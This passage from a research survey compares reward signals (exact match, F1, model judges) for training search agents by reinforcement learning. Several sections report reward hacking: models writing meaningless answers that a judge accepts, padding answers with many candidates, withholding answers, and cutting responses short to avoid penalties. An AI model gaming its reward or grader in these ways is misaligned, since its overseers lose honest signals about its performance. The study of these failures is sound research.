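A small example shows that the theorem fails without these extra assumptions. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 98% of the time, but uses the reference form in only half of those answers, so EM accepts 49%. Apply the paper's update rule once, with a penalty weight of 1:

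| Reward | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | 98% | almost 100% | 0.12 |
| EM | 49% | 88% | 0.44 |

All three conditions hold, yet the policy trained with EM moves more than three times as far. Most of that movement is from one correct wording to another, so a large distance between two policies doesn't mean that the model has learned more about the question.

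False negatives can still slow learning. The better evidence for this is the early 15-point gap in problems with no accepted attempt.

### Correcting the update instead of the checker

Researchers who know how often a checker errs may be able to adjust the training update without finding the individual mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two such corrections. Its example of a false negative is a checker rejecting 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3.

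The *backward* correction rescales the reward using the rates of both false negatives and false positives. The *forward* correction changes the weights in the update so that its average direction matches that of an update based on correct rewards. It requires only the false-negative rate, which the team estimated during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of them was enough.

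Cai and colleagues report that both corrections beat uncorrected training, and that the forward one converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. In the figures Gupta and Joshi give, training with the forward correction scored 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format, compared with 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

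The large gain is surprising because the correction doesn't identify which rejected answers were right. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate, which may explain the gain. Larger updates can make up for a weaker signal, so the model learns more in a run of fixed length. If they are right, much of the 10.8-point gap came from slower learning.

Uncorrected errors may also damage abilities outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on ARC-C, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. None of the other experiments in this section looked for side effects so far from the training task, so it is hard to know how common they are.

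These corrections don't work when the reference answers themselves are wrong. In research from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), wrong references reduced test accuracy by more than nine points, and existing algorithmic fixes did not prevent the loss. Gupta and Joshi add that the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates. A wrong reference causes a false negative for the right answer and a false positive for the wrong answer it gives, so these results don't isolate the harm from false negatives.

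The same research found that supposedly "100% incorrect" references had looked harmless in an earlier experiment because many of them were false negatives, correct answers that had been marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi explain how this can happen. When researchers collected answers that a model had apparently got wrong, 16.4% were in fact right. They had been marked wrong because the reference list was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

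### A delay or a lasting loss?

The theory from Rad and colleagues predicts that random errors only slow learning as long as Youden's J is positive, but several experiments ended with lower accuracy. The stopping point explains part of the difference. A run that needs twice as many steps will look worse if it stops at the same step as a clean run, which is probably what happened to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' own coding experiments, a model trained with J at 0.3 and mostly false negatives scored 16.0, compared with 20.8 for clean training. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found a lasting gap, but it used the extra compute for more attempts per problem rather than more steps, so it doesn't show whether longer training would close the gap.

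The penalty for drifting from the starting model can turn a delay into a permanent loss. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain why random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' study. That study also left out the usual limit on the size of an update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points. But the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Egashira and colleagues don't list one among their settings and OLMo still lost 13.5 points.

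For string matching, the most important factor seems to be whether the model can write its answer in an accepted form. Both models could easily avoid the formula code, and they lost at most half a point. Qwen could also write Chinese, so it still learned under a rule that rejected nearly every correct answer. More steps shouldn't help if no attempt can match the reference, but Egashira and colleagues don't report a run that tests this.

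Xu and colleagues' results are at least consistent with this explanation. Qwen2.5 trained with the faulty checker lost almost nothing on ordinary tests, but about 10 points on problems whose answers the checker handles badly. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned the accepted form where it could and missed the gains on other questions, although the lenient grader could also produce it.

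Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the model, for reasons that nobody has explained well. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which researchers reversed all the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5 7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, even though J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how well other models tolerate errors.

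The evidence so far suggests that avoidable false negatives mostly slow training, while unavoidable ones prevent the model from learning from the affected questions. Random errors do an intermediate amount of harm, which depends heavily on the model and the training set-up.

It's uncertain how far these results apply to search agents. The controlled runs used sums, and the others mostly used mathematics or code with small models. A sum has one numerical answer, and changing the text around it doesn't make it harder to compute. For a search agent, the wording is often part of the answer, and choosing an accepted name may require knowledge that the agent lacks. Wrongly scoring an answer zero also penalizes the agent's search queries, which have no equivalent in these experiments.

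Gupta and Joshi searched for studies published up to September 2026 and found none that examined verifier errors during the training of agents on long tasks. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same search agent on the same questions, one with a single reference answer for each question and the other with every acceptable name and translation. People could then grade both agents' answers for meaning and compare the searches that led to them.

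## Search agents trained with Exact Match compared with agents trained on F1

In a simpler version of this test, several teams each trained copies of one search agent on the same questions, rewarding one copy with EM and another with token F1. The copy trained on F1 did better with a model of 0.8 billion parameters and in one study with a model of 7 billion. In another study at 7 billion, it did worse because it stopped giving answers.

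### Three rewards, three seeds

Jayadas and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons. They trained nine copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B on MuSiQue with GRPO, three with each reward (EM, F1, and F1 with the 0.1 floor for well-formatted answers). All nine runs used the same prompt, search engine and training settings. Each reward was run once with each of the same three random seeds, which fixed the order of the questions.

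The team tested each agent every 10 training steps on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. The computing grant limited the length of the runs, and some ran longer than others, so the main comparison uses each agent's best EM score within the first 180 steps, a little over half of one pass through the data. The untrained model scored 0.092.

| Training reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean EM score |
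|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| F1 with the 0.1 floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

All nine agents improved a great deal. The agents trained on EM scored lowest with every seed, even though EM was also the test metric. The agents trained on the two F1 rewards scored too close together to rank.

If the reward made no difference, EM would come last all three times with probability 1/27, or about 4%. Jayadas and colleagues add that the chance of the same reward, whichever it was, coming last all three times is 11%, which is the fairer figure for anyone who did not already suspect EM.

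They also point out that they chose each agent's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) using the same questions on which they report its score. Picking the best of 18 or more noisy scores inflates all the results, perhaps unequally. Only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and EM at seed 44 is clearly larger than this effect. But EM's score at that seed later rose from 0.249 to 0.318 by step 310, ahead of the floored reward's 0.309 but behind plain F1's 0.352, so EM may simply start slowly. *Reason-over-Search M5*, a public collection of every checkpoint's scores from the nine runs, would let others repeat the comparison with a different selection rule, such as always taking the last checkpoint.

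If many groups of rollouts get only zeros, training with EM should start slowly. Early in training, under 5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If that chance were 4.5% for every question, 79% of groups of five would contain no match, and EM would give no signal for those groups. The team didn't record how often this happened, so they offer it as a hypothesis. Consistent with it, the EM runs had the smallest updates at every seed. If the hypothesis is right, larger groups might help as much as switching to F1.

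### Finishing an answer

The agents trained on EM seem to have lost most of their points by not answering. On the four benchmarks that require combining several facts, 22.8% of their rollouts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among the rollouts that did answer after two searches, the EM agents were the most accurate, at 0.386, compared with 0.378 for F1 and 0.341 for F1 with the floor.

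A rough calculation suggests that unfinished rollouts are enough to explain the gap between EM and plain F1. The EM agents finished 77.2% of their rollouts and the F1 agents 87.3%, a ratio of 0.88. Their average scores were 0.271 and 0.305, a ratio of 0.89. The two ratios are this close partly by luck, since the average scores cover three more benchmarks than the completion rates, and the questions an agent fails to finish are probably harder than the rest.

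The likely cause is the 8,192-token limit, since an agent that is still searching when it reaches the limit gets no reward. Under EM, an agent that stops in time but answers incorrectly also gets zero, so it gains little by stopping. F1 often gives some reward for a wrong answer, and the floor gives at least 0.1 for any well-formatted one. The share of unfinished rollouts is highest under EM, lower under F1, and lowest with the floor.

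The training logs are consistent with this. By the end of training, both F1 rewards had cut the share of rollouts that hit the limit to about 1%, while for EM it was 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6% at the three seeds. In the longest runs, the F1 agent went from 6.6 searches per question to 3.4 and nearly halved the text it produced, while the EM agent ended at 6.2 searches. In seven of the nine runs, checkpoints that searched more tended to score higher, so searching less did not in itself make the agents more accurate.

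An agent can also finish more often without answering correctly much more often. At seed 42, the floor raised the share of rollouts with a valid answer from 89.3% to 98.2%, but the EM score rose by only 0.9 points. In the longest runs, the floored reward produced the highest training reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches on the training questions (20.5%). Someone comparing the training reward curves would therefore choose the floored reward, even though its higher values did not reflect more exact matches.

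### The agent that stopped answering

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They rebuilt Search-R1 and changed one component at a time. To compare rewards, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using PPO and a prompt that doesn't ask for written reasoning. The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks.

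| Training reward | 7B: EM score | 7B: F1 score | 3B: EM score | 3B: F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The larger agent trained on plain F1 did worse than the one trained on EM, even when both were scored by F1. The paper describes EM as consistently better, which is true of the averages but not of every benchmark. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the larger F1 agent scored 0.392 on EM, compared with 0.360 for the EM agent. At 3 billion parameters, the two rewards give nearly equal results.

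The training curves explain the F1 agents' poor results better than the averages do. At certain points the score fell sharply, and the share of rollouts containing an answer fell with it. When the agent did answer, it was about as accurate as before. Xu, Lu and colleagues call this *answer avoidance* and argue that the agent learned to give no answer instead of a wrong one, because both earn zero.

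A problem with this explanation is that the agent's accuracy on the questions it still answered stayed roughly flat. It would have risen if the agent had mainly withheld answers it was likely to get wrong. The agent seems to have withheld answers more or less regardless of whether they were likely to be right.

The other problem is that EM also gives zero for both a wrong answer and a missing one. Under F1, a wrong answer can earn partial credit, so F1 should discourage withholding answers more than EM does. This fits the unfinished rollouts at 0.8 billion parameters, where the agent trained on EM left more answers missing. Equal zeros can explain why the agent had no incentive to resume answering once it had begun to withhold answers, but not why it began to do so under F1.

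Answer avoidance also occurs with EM. The same paper's appendix describes an agent trained on EM that, late in training, refused to answer. Its prompt was different, requiring it to write out its reasoning after each search, and it filled its output with repeated reasoning tags before it collapsed. Jayadas and colleagues trained on plain F1 with three seeds, and none of the runs collapsed this way. They conclude that the cause is still unknown, which seems right.

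#### Paying the agent to act

To stop the collapse, Xu, Lu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it never answered:

$$R = \mathrm{F1} - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An agent that searches and then answers incorrectly now gets 0, while one that searches and gives no answer gets −0.1. The 0.1 floor from *ReSearch* creates the same difference by rewarding an answer instead of penalizing a missing one.

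The penalties made training stable, and both F1 agents overtook their EM counterparts. But no run combined EM with the same penalties, and EM might have gained just as much from them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that F1 is the better reward once the agent has an incentive to answer.

The lead over EM is also small at 7 billion parameters (0.7 points on the EM score), though it is 2.4 points at 3 billion. The paper gives one score per reward, with no range across seeds.

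Other choices mattered about as much as the reward:

- Keeping EM but asking for written reasoning lowered the 7-billion-parameter agent's score from 0.422 to 0.403.
- Keeping EM but replacing PPO with REINFORCE, an older method that uses neither a second network nor a group average as a baseline, raised the 3-billion-parameter agent's score from 0.297 to 0.328. That is more than the penalties achieved.
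- The rebuilt Search-R1 scored 0.403, while Jin and colleagues had reported 0.431 for their best agent of that size. The team couldn't close this gap, and it is nearly as large as the one between EM and plain F1.

The number of searches also depended on the training algorithm. With EM as the reward throughout, the 7-billion-parameter agent made 1.97 searches per question under PPO, even on questions that need only one fact. It made 1.44 under GRPO and 1.35 under REINFORCE. The smaller agent always searched once. So one can't attribute an agent's search habits to its reward without holding the training algorithm fixed.

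Penalties can also harm training. In an experiment with F1, Liu and colleagues penalized the agent for every search to make it more efficient. The agent learned faster at first, but then it began cutting its responses short to avoid the penalty, and its performance collapsed after step 100. Adding their separate reward for useful searches prevented this.

### Long answers and a puzzling report

EM favours short answers more strongly than F1 does. In the first 250 steps of the 7-billion-parameter runs, Xu, Lu and colleagues recorded an average answer length of 2.85 (presumably in words) under F1 and 2.42 under EM. They attribute part of F1's poor result to the longer answers, but a difference of about half a word seems a weak explanation compared with the agent's failure to keep answering.

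R1-Searcher is a search agent from March 2025. Its developers compared EM, F1 and cover match as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model, and F1 gave the best results. F1 also led to longer responses than EM. Jayadas and colleagues describe the comparison as a side experiment with a single seed, so it adds only a little to the evidence for F1.

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with a language model in place of the search engine. In preliminary runs with "exact match" as the reward, they found that the agent often wrote very long answers to improve its chances of including the correct one, so they switched to F1. The long answers are hard to understand, since EM favours short ones. They give no numbers for the preliminary runs.

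Under true EM, an agent that padded its answers would lose every reward it had been getting. Sun and colleagues use this strict definition to evaluate their agents, but the padding suggests that the early reward only checked whether the answer contained the reference, as cover match does. The paper gives no formula for the early reward, so this is unconfirmed.

An experiment in *A²Search* produced the same behaviour on purpose. Its agents may list several answers, and a rollout with at least one accepted answer earns

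$$R = (1 - \alpha) + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{AnsF1}$$

where AnsF1 is an F1 score that counts whole answers instead of words, and $\alpha$ sets how much it matters. Suppose a question has one accepted answer and the agent lists it among ten. AnsF1 is then 2/11, or 0.18. With $\alpha$ at 0.8 the reward is 0.35, and with $\alpha$ at 0.2 it is 0.84, nearly as much as for the right answer alone. Agents trained with the higher value settled on roughly one answer per question. Those trained with the lower value quickly learned to list many.

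Sun and colleagues' main results can't show whether EM or F1 is the better reward, because they used F1 for every agent they trained by reinforcement learning, including their version of Search-R1.

### Zeros that come from the search corpus

These comparisons treat the reward as what differs, but an agent can also score zero because the document it needs is missing from the collection it searches. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many search agents use contains every supporting document listed in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They found that 295,331 were missing. Of the 9,000 questions they sampled for training, 3,321 (37%) lacked some of their evidence.

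They then looked at what an agent trained on EM did with those 3,321 questions:

- For 1,624 of them, no attempt matched the reference, so the rewards taught the agent nothing.
- For 831, every attempt matched, which also taught it nothing.
- For the other 866, some attempts matched and some didn't, so the agent learned from the difference.

The first group makes up 18% of the training set. A missing document is a simpler explanation for many of its zeros than poor reasoning by the agent or the strictness of EM, but the rewards alone don't show the cause. Some of those zeros may have gone to correct answers that were worded differently.

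The 866 mixed groups may do more harm. Zhao and colleagues suspect that most of the correct answers there came from the model's memory. If so, the update reinforces whatever searches the model ran before it happened to remember the answer. Some of the 3,321 questions they call unanswerable from this corpus may still be answerable, since another article may contain the same fact.

When they added the missing documents and retrained, the average EM score rose by 2 to 6 points, depending on which of four training methods they used. The differences between the methods were smaller than this gain. To check the cause, they removed the affected questions and trained again on both versions of the corpus. The agent trained on EM alone then scored almost the same with the old corpus (45.81) as with the repaired one (46.09).

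EM and plain F1 differ by about three points in both of the studies that give numbers, but in opposite directions. Both studies used the 2018 Wikipedia, and each trained on at least one of the datasets with missing documents. An agent that keeps looking for an article that doesn't exist could easily run into the token limit, so the corpus may account for some of the unfinished rollouts at 0.8 billion parameters. F1 would at least have rewarded those agents for stopping to guess. The nine runs would be worth repeating with the repaired corpus to see if EM still comes last.

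The format an agent uses for its search requests can matter more than the choice of reward. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on EM with two formats, and it scored 49.49 with the format it had learned in its original training and 42.40 with the one from Search-R1.

### Partial credit is not credit for meaning

A better result with F1 does not by itself show that EM's false negatives harm training. F1 gives credit to some correct answers that EM rejects, but also to wrong ones such as "West Germany". Credit for either kind can break a tie in reward within a group or encourage an agent to finish. None of the studies measured how much of F1's advantage came from the correct answers.

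Both rewards give zero to "Deutschland" and to every other correct answer that shares no word with its reference. Switching from EM to F1 doesn't fix these errors, so the comparisons can't measure how much harm the errors do, whichever reward performs better.

The tests can reject the same correct answers as the rewards. Xu, Lu and colleagues evaluated with EM and F1. Jayadas and colleagues added cover match and argued that the ranking doesn't depend on the metric, since agents trained with EM came last on all three. This eases the concern about extra words but doesn't address translations or synonyms, which score zero on all three metrics. The team lists the lack of human or model judges among its limitations. R1-Searcher is an exception, because its developers also used a model judge.

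The cover match scores are still somewhat informative about wording, because an answer that passes cover match but fails EM contains the reference plus extra text. The last column below is the difference between the two scores divided by the cover match score, using the averages over the three seeds.

| Training reward | EM score | F1 score | Cover match score | Share of cover matches that EM rejects |
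|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.146 | 37% |
| EM | 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.300 | 10% |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.370 | 18% |
| F1 with the 0.1 floor | 0.307 | 0.389 | 0.353 | 13% |

The agents learned to drop extra words under all three rewards, and most thoroughly under EM. This is the drift towards the reference form that the calculation predicts, and it occurs in real search agents. Testing with EM therefore favours the agents trained on it. Agents trained on plain F1 lead those trained on EM by 3.4 points when tested with EM and by 7.0 points when tested with cover match. Some of the additional cover matches will be wrong answers that happen to contain the reference, so the true lead may be between these figures.

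The same reasoning doesn't explain F1's loss in the study where EM did better. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained on F1 scored 8.0 points higher on the F1 test than on the EM test, and for the agent trained on EM the gap was 7.4 points. If the F1 agent had lost mainly because its wording was longer or looser, its gap should have been much larger than the EM agent's, so missing answers are the better explanation.

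Regrading the existing answers would take little work and could help explain why the agents trained on EM score lower. The public collection of scores from the nine runs doesn't include the answers, which its authors keep separately. Researchers could take a few hundred questions, grade all nine agents' answers by meaning, and count how many correct ones each string metric had rejected. If the agents trained on EM gave fewer correct answers, however worded, that would suggest they learned more slowly. If they gave about as many, most of their deficit would come from how they worded their answers.

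## Replacing string matching with graders that judge meaning

Unlike the string rewards, a model judge can accept "Deutschland" when the reference answer is "Germany". In the comparisons below, agents trained with a judge did better than agents trained with a string reward, by 2 to 9 points in the papers that report a number. But judges also reward some wrong answers, which EM rarely does, and a model can learn to exploit these errors during training.

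### Runs in which only the reward changed

In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about images by searching the live web. Their main reward uses EM. In a side experiment, they trained one agent with EM and another with GPT-4o as the judge, both on a subset of the usual training questions. The last column of the table shows how much of its search allowance each agent used.

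| Test | Accuracy, EM reward | Accuracy, GPT-4o reward | Gain | Change in search use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 59.1% | 62.1% | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| InfoSeek | 57.1% | 59.1% | +2.0 | +13.5 |
| MMSearch | 55.6% | 61.9% | +6.3 | +0.9 |
| SimpleVQA | 58.1% | 59.8% | +1.7 | +15.8 |
| LiveVQA | 48.5% | 54.7% | +6.2 | −9.3 |
| Average | 55.7% | 59.5% | +3.8 | +5.3 |

The agent trained with GPT-4o searched more on average, but that doesn't seem to be why it did better. Its gains were smallest on the two tests where its searching increased most, and on LiveVQA it gained 6.2 points while searching less.

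A bigger worry is that GPT-4o also graded the test answers, using the same prompt as in training. The prompt allows an answer that is more specific than the reference, a number in different units, or a name with an extra middle name. These rules are sensible and cover several of the false negatives that EM produces. But one of the two agents was trained with this grader, so part of the 3.8 points may come from learning what the grader accepts.

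The choice of questions may have had the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues wanted short, unambiguous answers that a simple rule could check, and they discarded any question that an earlier version of the agent failed in all eight attempts. That probably removed many questions where no answer could match the reference, and a judge should help most on those questions.

Wan and colleagues trained with two different judges, which helps with the grading problem. Their agent also has 7 billion parameters and searches the live web, but it answers text questions. They trained it with token F1, then replaced F1 with verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and kept everything else the same. Over three runs with each reward, training with the judge clearly worked better than training with F1. The paper plots the gain as curves but doesn't report its size.

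The paper's overall improvement, from 61.4% to 71.1%, comes from four changes: the new reward, a new training algorithm, better training questions, and letting the agent recover from malformed search requests during the test. The last change added 1.2 points, and the remaining 8.5 came from the other three together.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, a more expensive model from the same family as the training judge, graded the test. The two models agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues read the 28 disagreements and found that the cheaper model was wrong in 15, rejecting 11 correct answers and accepting 4 wrong ones. This check can't find mistakes that both models make, and models from one family may well share some. However, training with GPT-5-Nano, from a different company, as the judge gave about the same results, so the gain probably doesn't depend on using related models for training and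 testing.

F1 rejects some correct answers and rewards some wrong ones, and the judge corrects both kinds of error. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from removing false negatives.

### An agent that can't change the wording

Jiang and colleagues tested a system, s3, in which the model being trained only searches for and selects passages. A second model, which stays fixed during training, writes an answer from those passages, and the first model gets a reward if the answer is correct.

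The searcher can influence the wording only through the passages it selects. If the second model tends to write full sentences, its answers will keep scoring zero under EM, however good the search was. The searcher therefore can't avoid most false negatives, whereas an ordinary search agent can learn to shorten its answers.

The team compared four training rewards. The bottom row shows a system that has no trained searcher and retrieves three passages using the original question.

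| Training reward | Six general datasets | Five medical datasets |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 50.5% | 70.3% |
| Cover match | 57.1% | 74.3% |
| Cover match, then a judge | 58.9% | 76.6% |
| Judge alone | 59.6% | 77.3% |
| (No trained searcher) | 51.1% | 74.6% |

The searcher trained with EM did slightly worse than using no trained searcher on the general questions and 4.3 points worse on the medical ones. This is the clearest evidence so far that unavoidable false negatives can stop a search agent from learning. However, Jiang and colleagues trained s3 for only about 20 steps, so a longer run with EM might have made some progress.

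Cover match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, achieves most of the improvement over EM without a judge. On the general datasets, it accounts for 6.6 of the 9.1 points between EM and the judge.

Surprisingly, the judge alone did better than cover match and the judge together, though the difference is only 0.7 points and could be chance. It may also arise because the combined reward accepts answers that the judge would reject, as long as they contain the reference. Many of those answers are probably wrong. For example, "not true" contains "true", which is why the team removed yes-or-no and true-or-false questions from training.

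The grading is more independent here than in the image experiment. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote and judged the answers during training, and Claude 3 Haiku did both in the test.

The appendix also explains the surprisingly low figure of 15.8% for EM's agreement with people. It is the share of the answers judged correct by human markers that EM also accepted.

### Checking strings first and asking a judge second

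The combined reward in s3 has two stages. A program first looks for the reference in the answer, and the judge reads only the answers that fail this check. Huawei Cloud's Post-Training Team (2026), in *SearchArt*, uses the same order to train a search agent with 27 billion parameters:

$$R(q, y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a rule confirms that } y \text{ matches } y^* \\ \mathrm{Judge}(q, y, y^*) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

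- $q$ is the question.
- $y$ is the agent's answer and $y^*$ the reference answer.
- $\mathrm{Judge}$ is a score from 0 to 1 that a language model assigns.

The rules in *SearchArt* include EM, numeric comparison, and set comparison. They can accept an answer but not reject it, so when they find no match, *SearchArt* treats the result as inconclusive and passes the answer to the judge. The paper lists paraphrases, alternative names, and differences in language or formatting as typical reasons the rules find no match.

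The judge in *SearchArt* receives the question, so it can assess whether an answer makes sense as a reply. The judge in s3 receives only the answer and the references, and checks whether the answer contains one of them. It can match "twenty-five" with "25", but it has no good way to recognise a correct answer that the dataset doesn't list.

*SearchArt* also deals with the objection that users may want a reply in their own language. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model to imitate successful searches by stronger models, leaving out examples where the question and reply were in different languages. The agent can learn which language to use from the remaining examples, while the judge can still credit a correct answer in another language. The finished agent scored 70.06 on BrowseComp, a difficult web-search test, but this doesn't show how much the reward contributed compared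 with the rest of the training.

Using EM as the first stage can still leave most answers for the judge to grade. In the earlier comparison, EM accepted only 17% of the answers from the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the judge would have had to grade the other 83%. For the agent from *Search-R1*, which had already trained on EM, the judge would have had to grade 56%.

A small judge may not cost much. Suppose a training run produces 100,000 answers, as in Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, and each judgement requires 300 tokens of input and a one-word reply. At $0.10 per million input tokens, judging every answer would cost about $3, compared with the $120 to $140 they spent on the run. The bill would be higher if the judge wrote out its reasoning. Running the judge locally also takes up hardware. Jiang and colleagues set aside one GPU for the model that wrote and judged the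 answers.

The string check also doesn't prevent false positives. Nearly every wrong answer fails the check and goes to the judge, which can mistakenly accept it.

### How a model learns to fool its judge

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied this problem in mathematics. They first tested three rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard after confirming that they agreed closely with human judgments. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of four datasets. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones.

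The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one of these checkers alone, and again with a small language model rechecking the answers the checker rejected. Rechecking raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 55.0% to 57.3%, comparing the best checkpoint from each run. It made training take 25.7% longer, but further training with the checker alone didn't close the gap. On general science questions, where the checker accepted only 47% of correct answers, rechecking brought a larger gain of 3.6 points. Xu and colleagues' TinyV, which also rechecks rejected answers, produced similar gains in mathematics.

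Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the judge by training it on examples of correct and incorrect verdicts. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the new judge recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were right.

It did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the model's answers to training questions fell. The model had learned to write certain answers that had no meaningful content but that the judge accepted. Its best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely above the run without a judge, and its accuracy later collapsed.

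A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to use as a reward. The close agreement between the two Gemini models, for example, doesn't show how either would grade answers from a model that had learned to fool it.

Huang and colleagues tested this by giving a range of judges 13 kinds of worthless or manipulative answer to 471 maths problems. Larger judges were usually harder to fool, but judges of the same size could differ widely. A general 72-billion-parameter model accepted 1.2% of the bad answers on average, while a version of the same size specialised for mathematics accepted 12.0%.

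The small judge from the successful run also accepted many of them. The researchers suggest that the model they were training was too weak to discover this flaw. If so, the same judge might fail with a stronger model.

Judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with one of these judges, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks for the whole run, and accuracy didn't collapse. They think written reasoning gives an answer more opportunity to mislead the judge.

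Another grader can also catch the problem during training, as GPT-4o did here. *SearchArt* uses a separate auditor to look for unreliable verdicts and signs of gaming. After each experiment, the team adds any new tricks to the auditor's instructions, but keeps the update only if the auditor then catches at least 95% of known cases and wrongly flags fewer than 5% of normal ones.

### The case for string matching

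Even developers who think string matching is inaccurate can argue for it on the grounds that its mistakes do less damage. EM rejects many correct answers, but it rewards a model only for producing the reference answer. A judge may make fewer mistakes overall and still ruin a training run if the model finds a mistake it can exploit repeatedly.

Egashira and colleagues' experiments with sums support this. Rejecting a format that the models could avoid did little lasting harm, but rewarding the word "python" ruined the models' accuracy.

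Wu and colleagues kept EM as the reward for their main agent even though using GPT-4o as the judge gave better results. They describe EM as simple, deterministic and scalable, and warn that a judge may be biased, costs more, and does poorly on questions beyond its own knowledge. They therefore choose questions whose answers are easy to check. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend rule-based checkers wherever these recognise nearly all correct answers, and a second-stage judge elsewhere.

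The argument is strong for EM but doesn't apply to F1 and cover match, which reward many more wrong answers. String matching's cost advantage is also shrinking, now that small judges are cheap and seem to grade well.

The argument also assumes that the model can learn to write answers in the accepted form. This assumption is reasonable for an agent answering English questions with well-known names, but it failed completely in s3. Training only on questions whose answers are easy to check avoids the problem, but in Xu and colleagues' maths experiment, a model trained that way did much worse on answers that were hard to check.

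### A multilingual agent trained with Exact Match

Matching the accepted form should be hardest when questions and sources are in several languages. In *MARS*, Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) used EM to train an agent for this setting. The agent searches collections of text in different languages by running commands that look for exact words. Its reward is the EM score, plus a bonus for reusing names it found in the collections and another for not repeating searches, minus a penalty for very long rollouts. It gets the bonuses only if its answer matches the reference exactly, so a correct answer in the wrong form earns neither the EM score nor the bonuses.

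The table gives EM scores for Qwen3.5-4B on the multilingual dataset MKQA.

| Language of the question | No search | Search, no training for it | Trained agent (MARS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.3% | 45.0% | 52.0% |
| Finnish | 12.3% | 34.1% | 37.1% |
| German | 19.2% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 5.0% | 26.5% |
| Japanese | 6.8% | 8.3% | 32.3% |
| Arabic | 7.1% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Korean | 7.1% | 6.6% | 21.8% |

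Before training, access to the text collections roughly doubled the score in English and German and nearly tripled it in Finnish. It made little difference in Japanese, Arabic and Korean, and in Chinese the score fell by more than half.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the agent searches. Names vary more between these languages, so a search for the exact words often misses the right page. That is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't easily explain why searching lowered the Chinese score.

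Another possible reason is that the agent found the answer on an English page and copied it in Latin letters. A person's name copied this way will often match the Finnish or German reference, but it can't match one in Chinese characters. EM gives zero to both a failed search and a correct name in the wrong script, and the paper doesn't use a model judge that could tell them apart. Someone could check this by reading a few dozen of the rejected Chinese answers.

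Whatever the cause, training helped a great deal, so EM can work as a reward in several languages. The agent improved even in Korean and German, which weren't among the MKQA training languages.

Some of the improvement seems to come from how answers are worded. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, adding the bonus for reusing names raised the EM score by 2.7 points but the cover match score by only 0.7. If the agent had mainly been finding more answers, both scores should have risen by similar amounts.

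Wording remained a problem even after training. The larger agent scored 40.6% on EM and 55.5% on cover match in the languages it had trained on, so EM rejected 27% of the answers that contained the reference. The figure was 10% for the English-language agents that Jayadas and colleagues trained with EM. The difference suggests that the accepted form is harder to learn across several languages, although the two experiments used different models and questions, and some answers that contain the reference are wrong.

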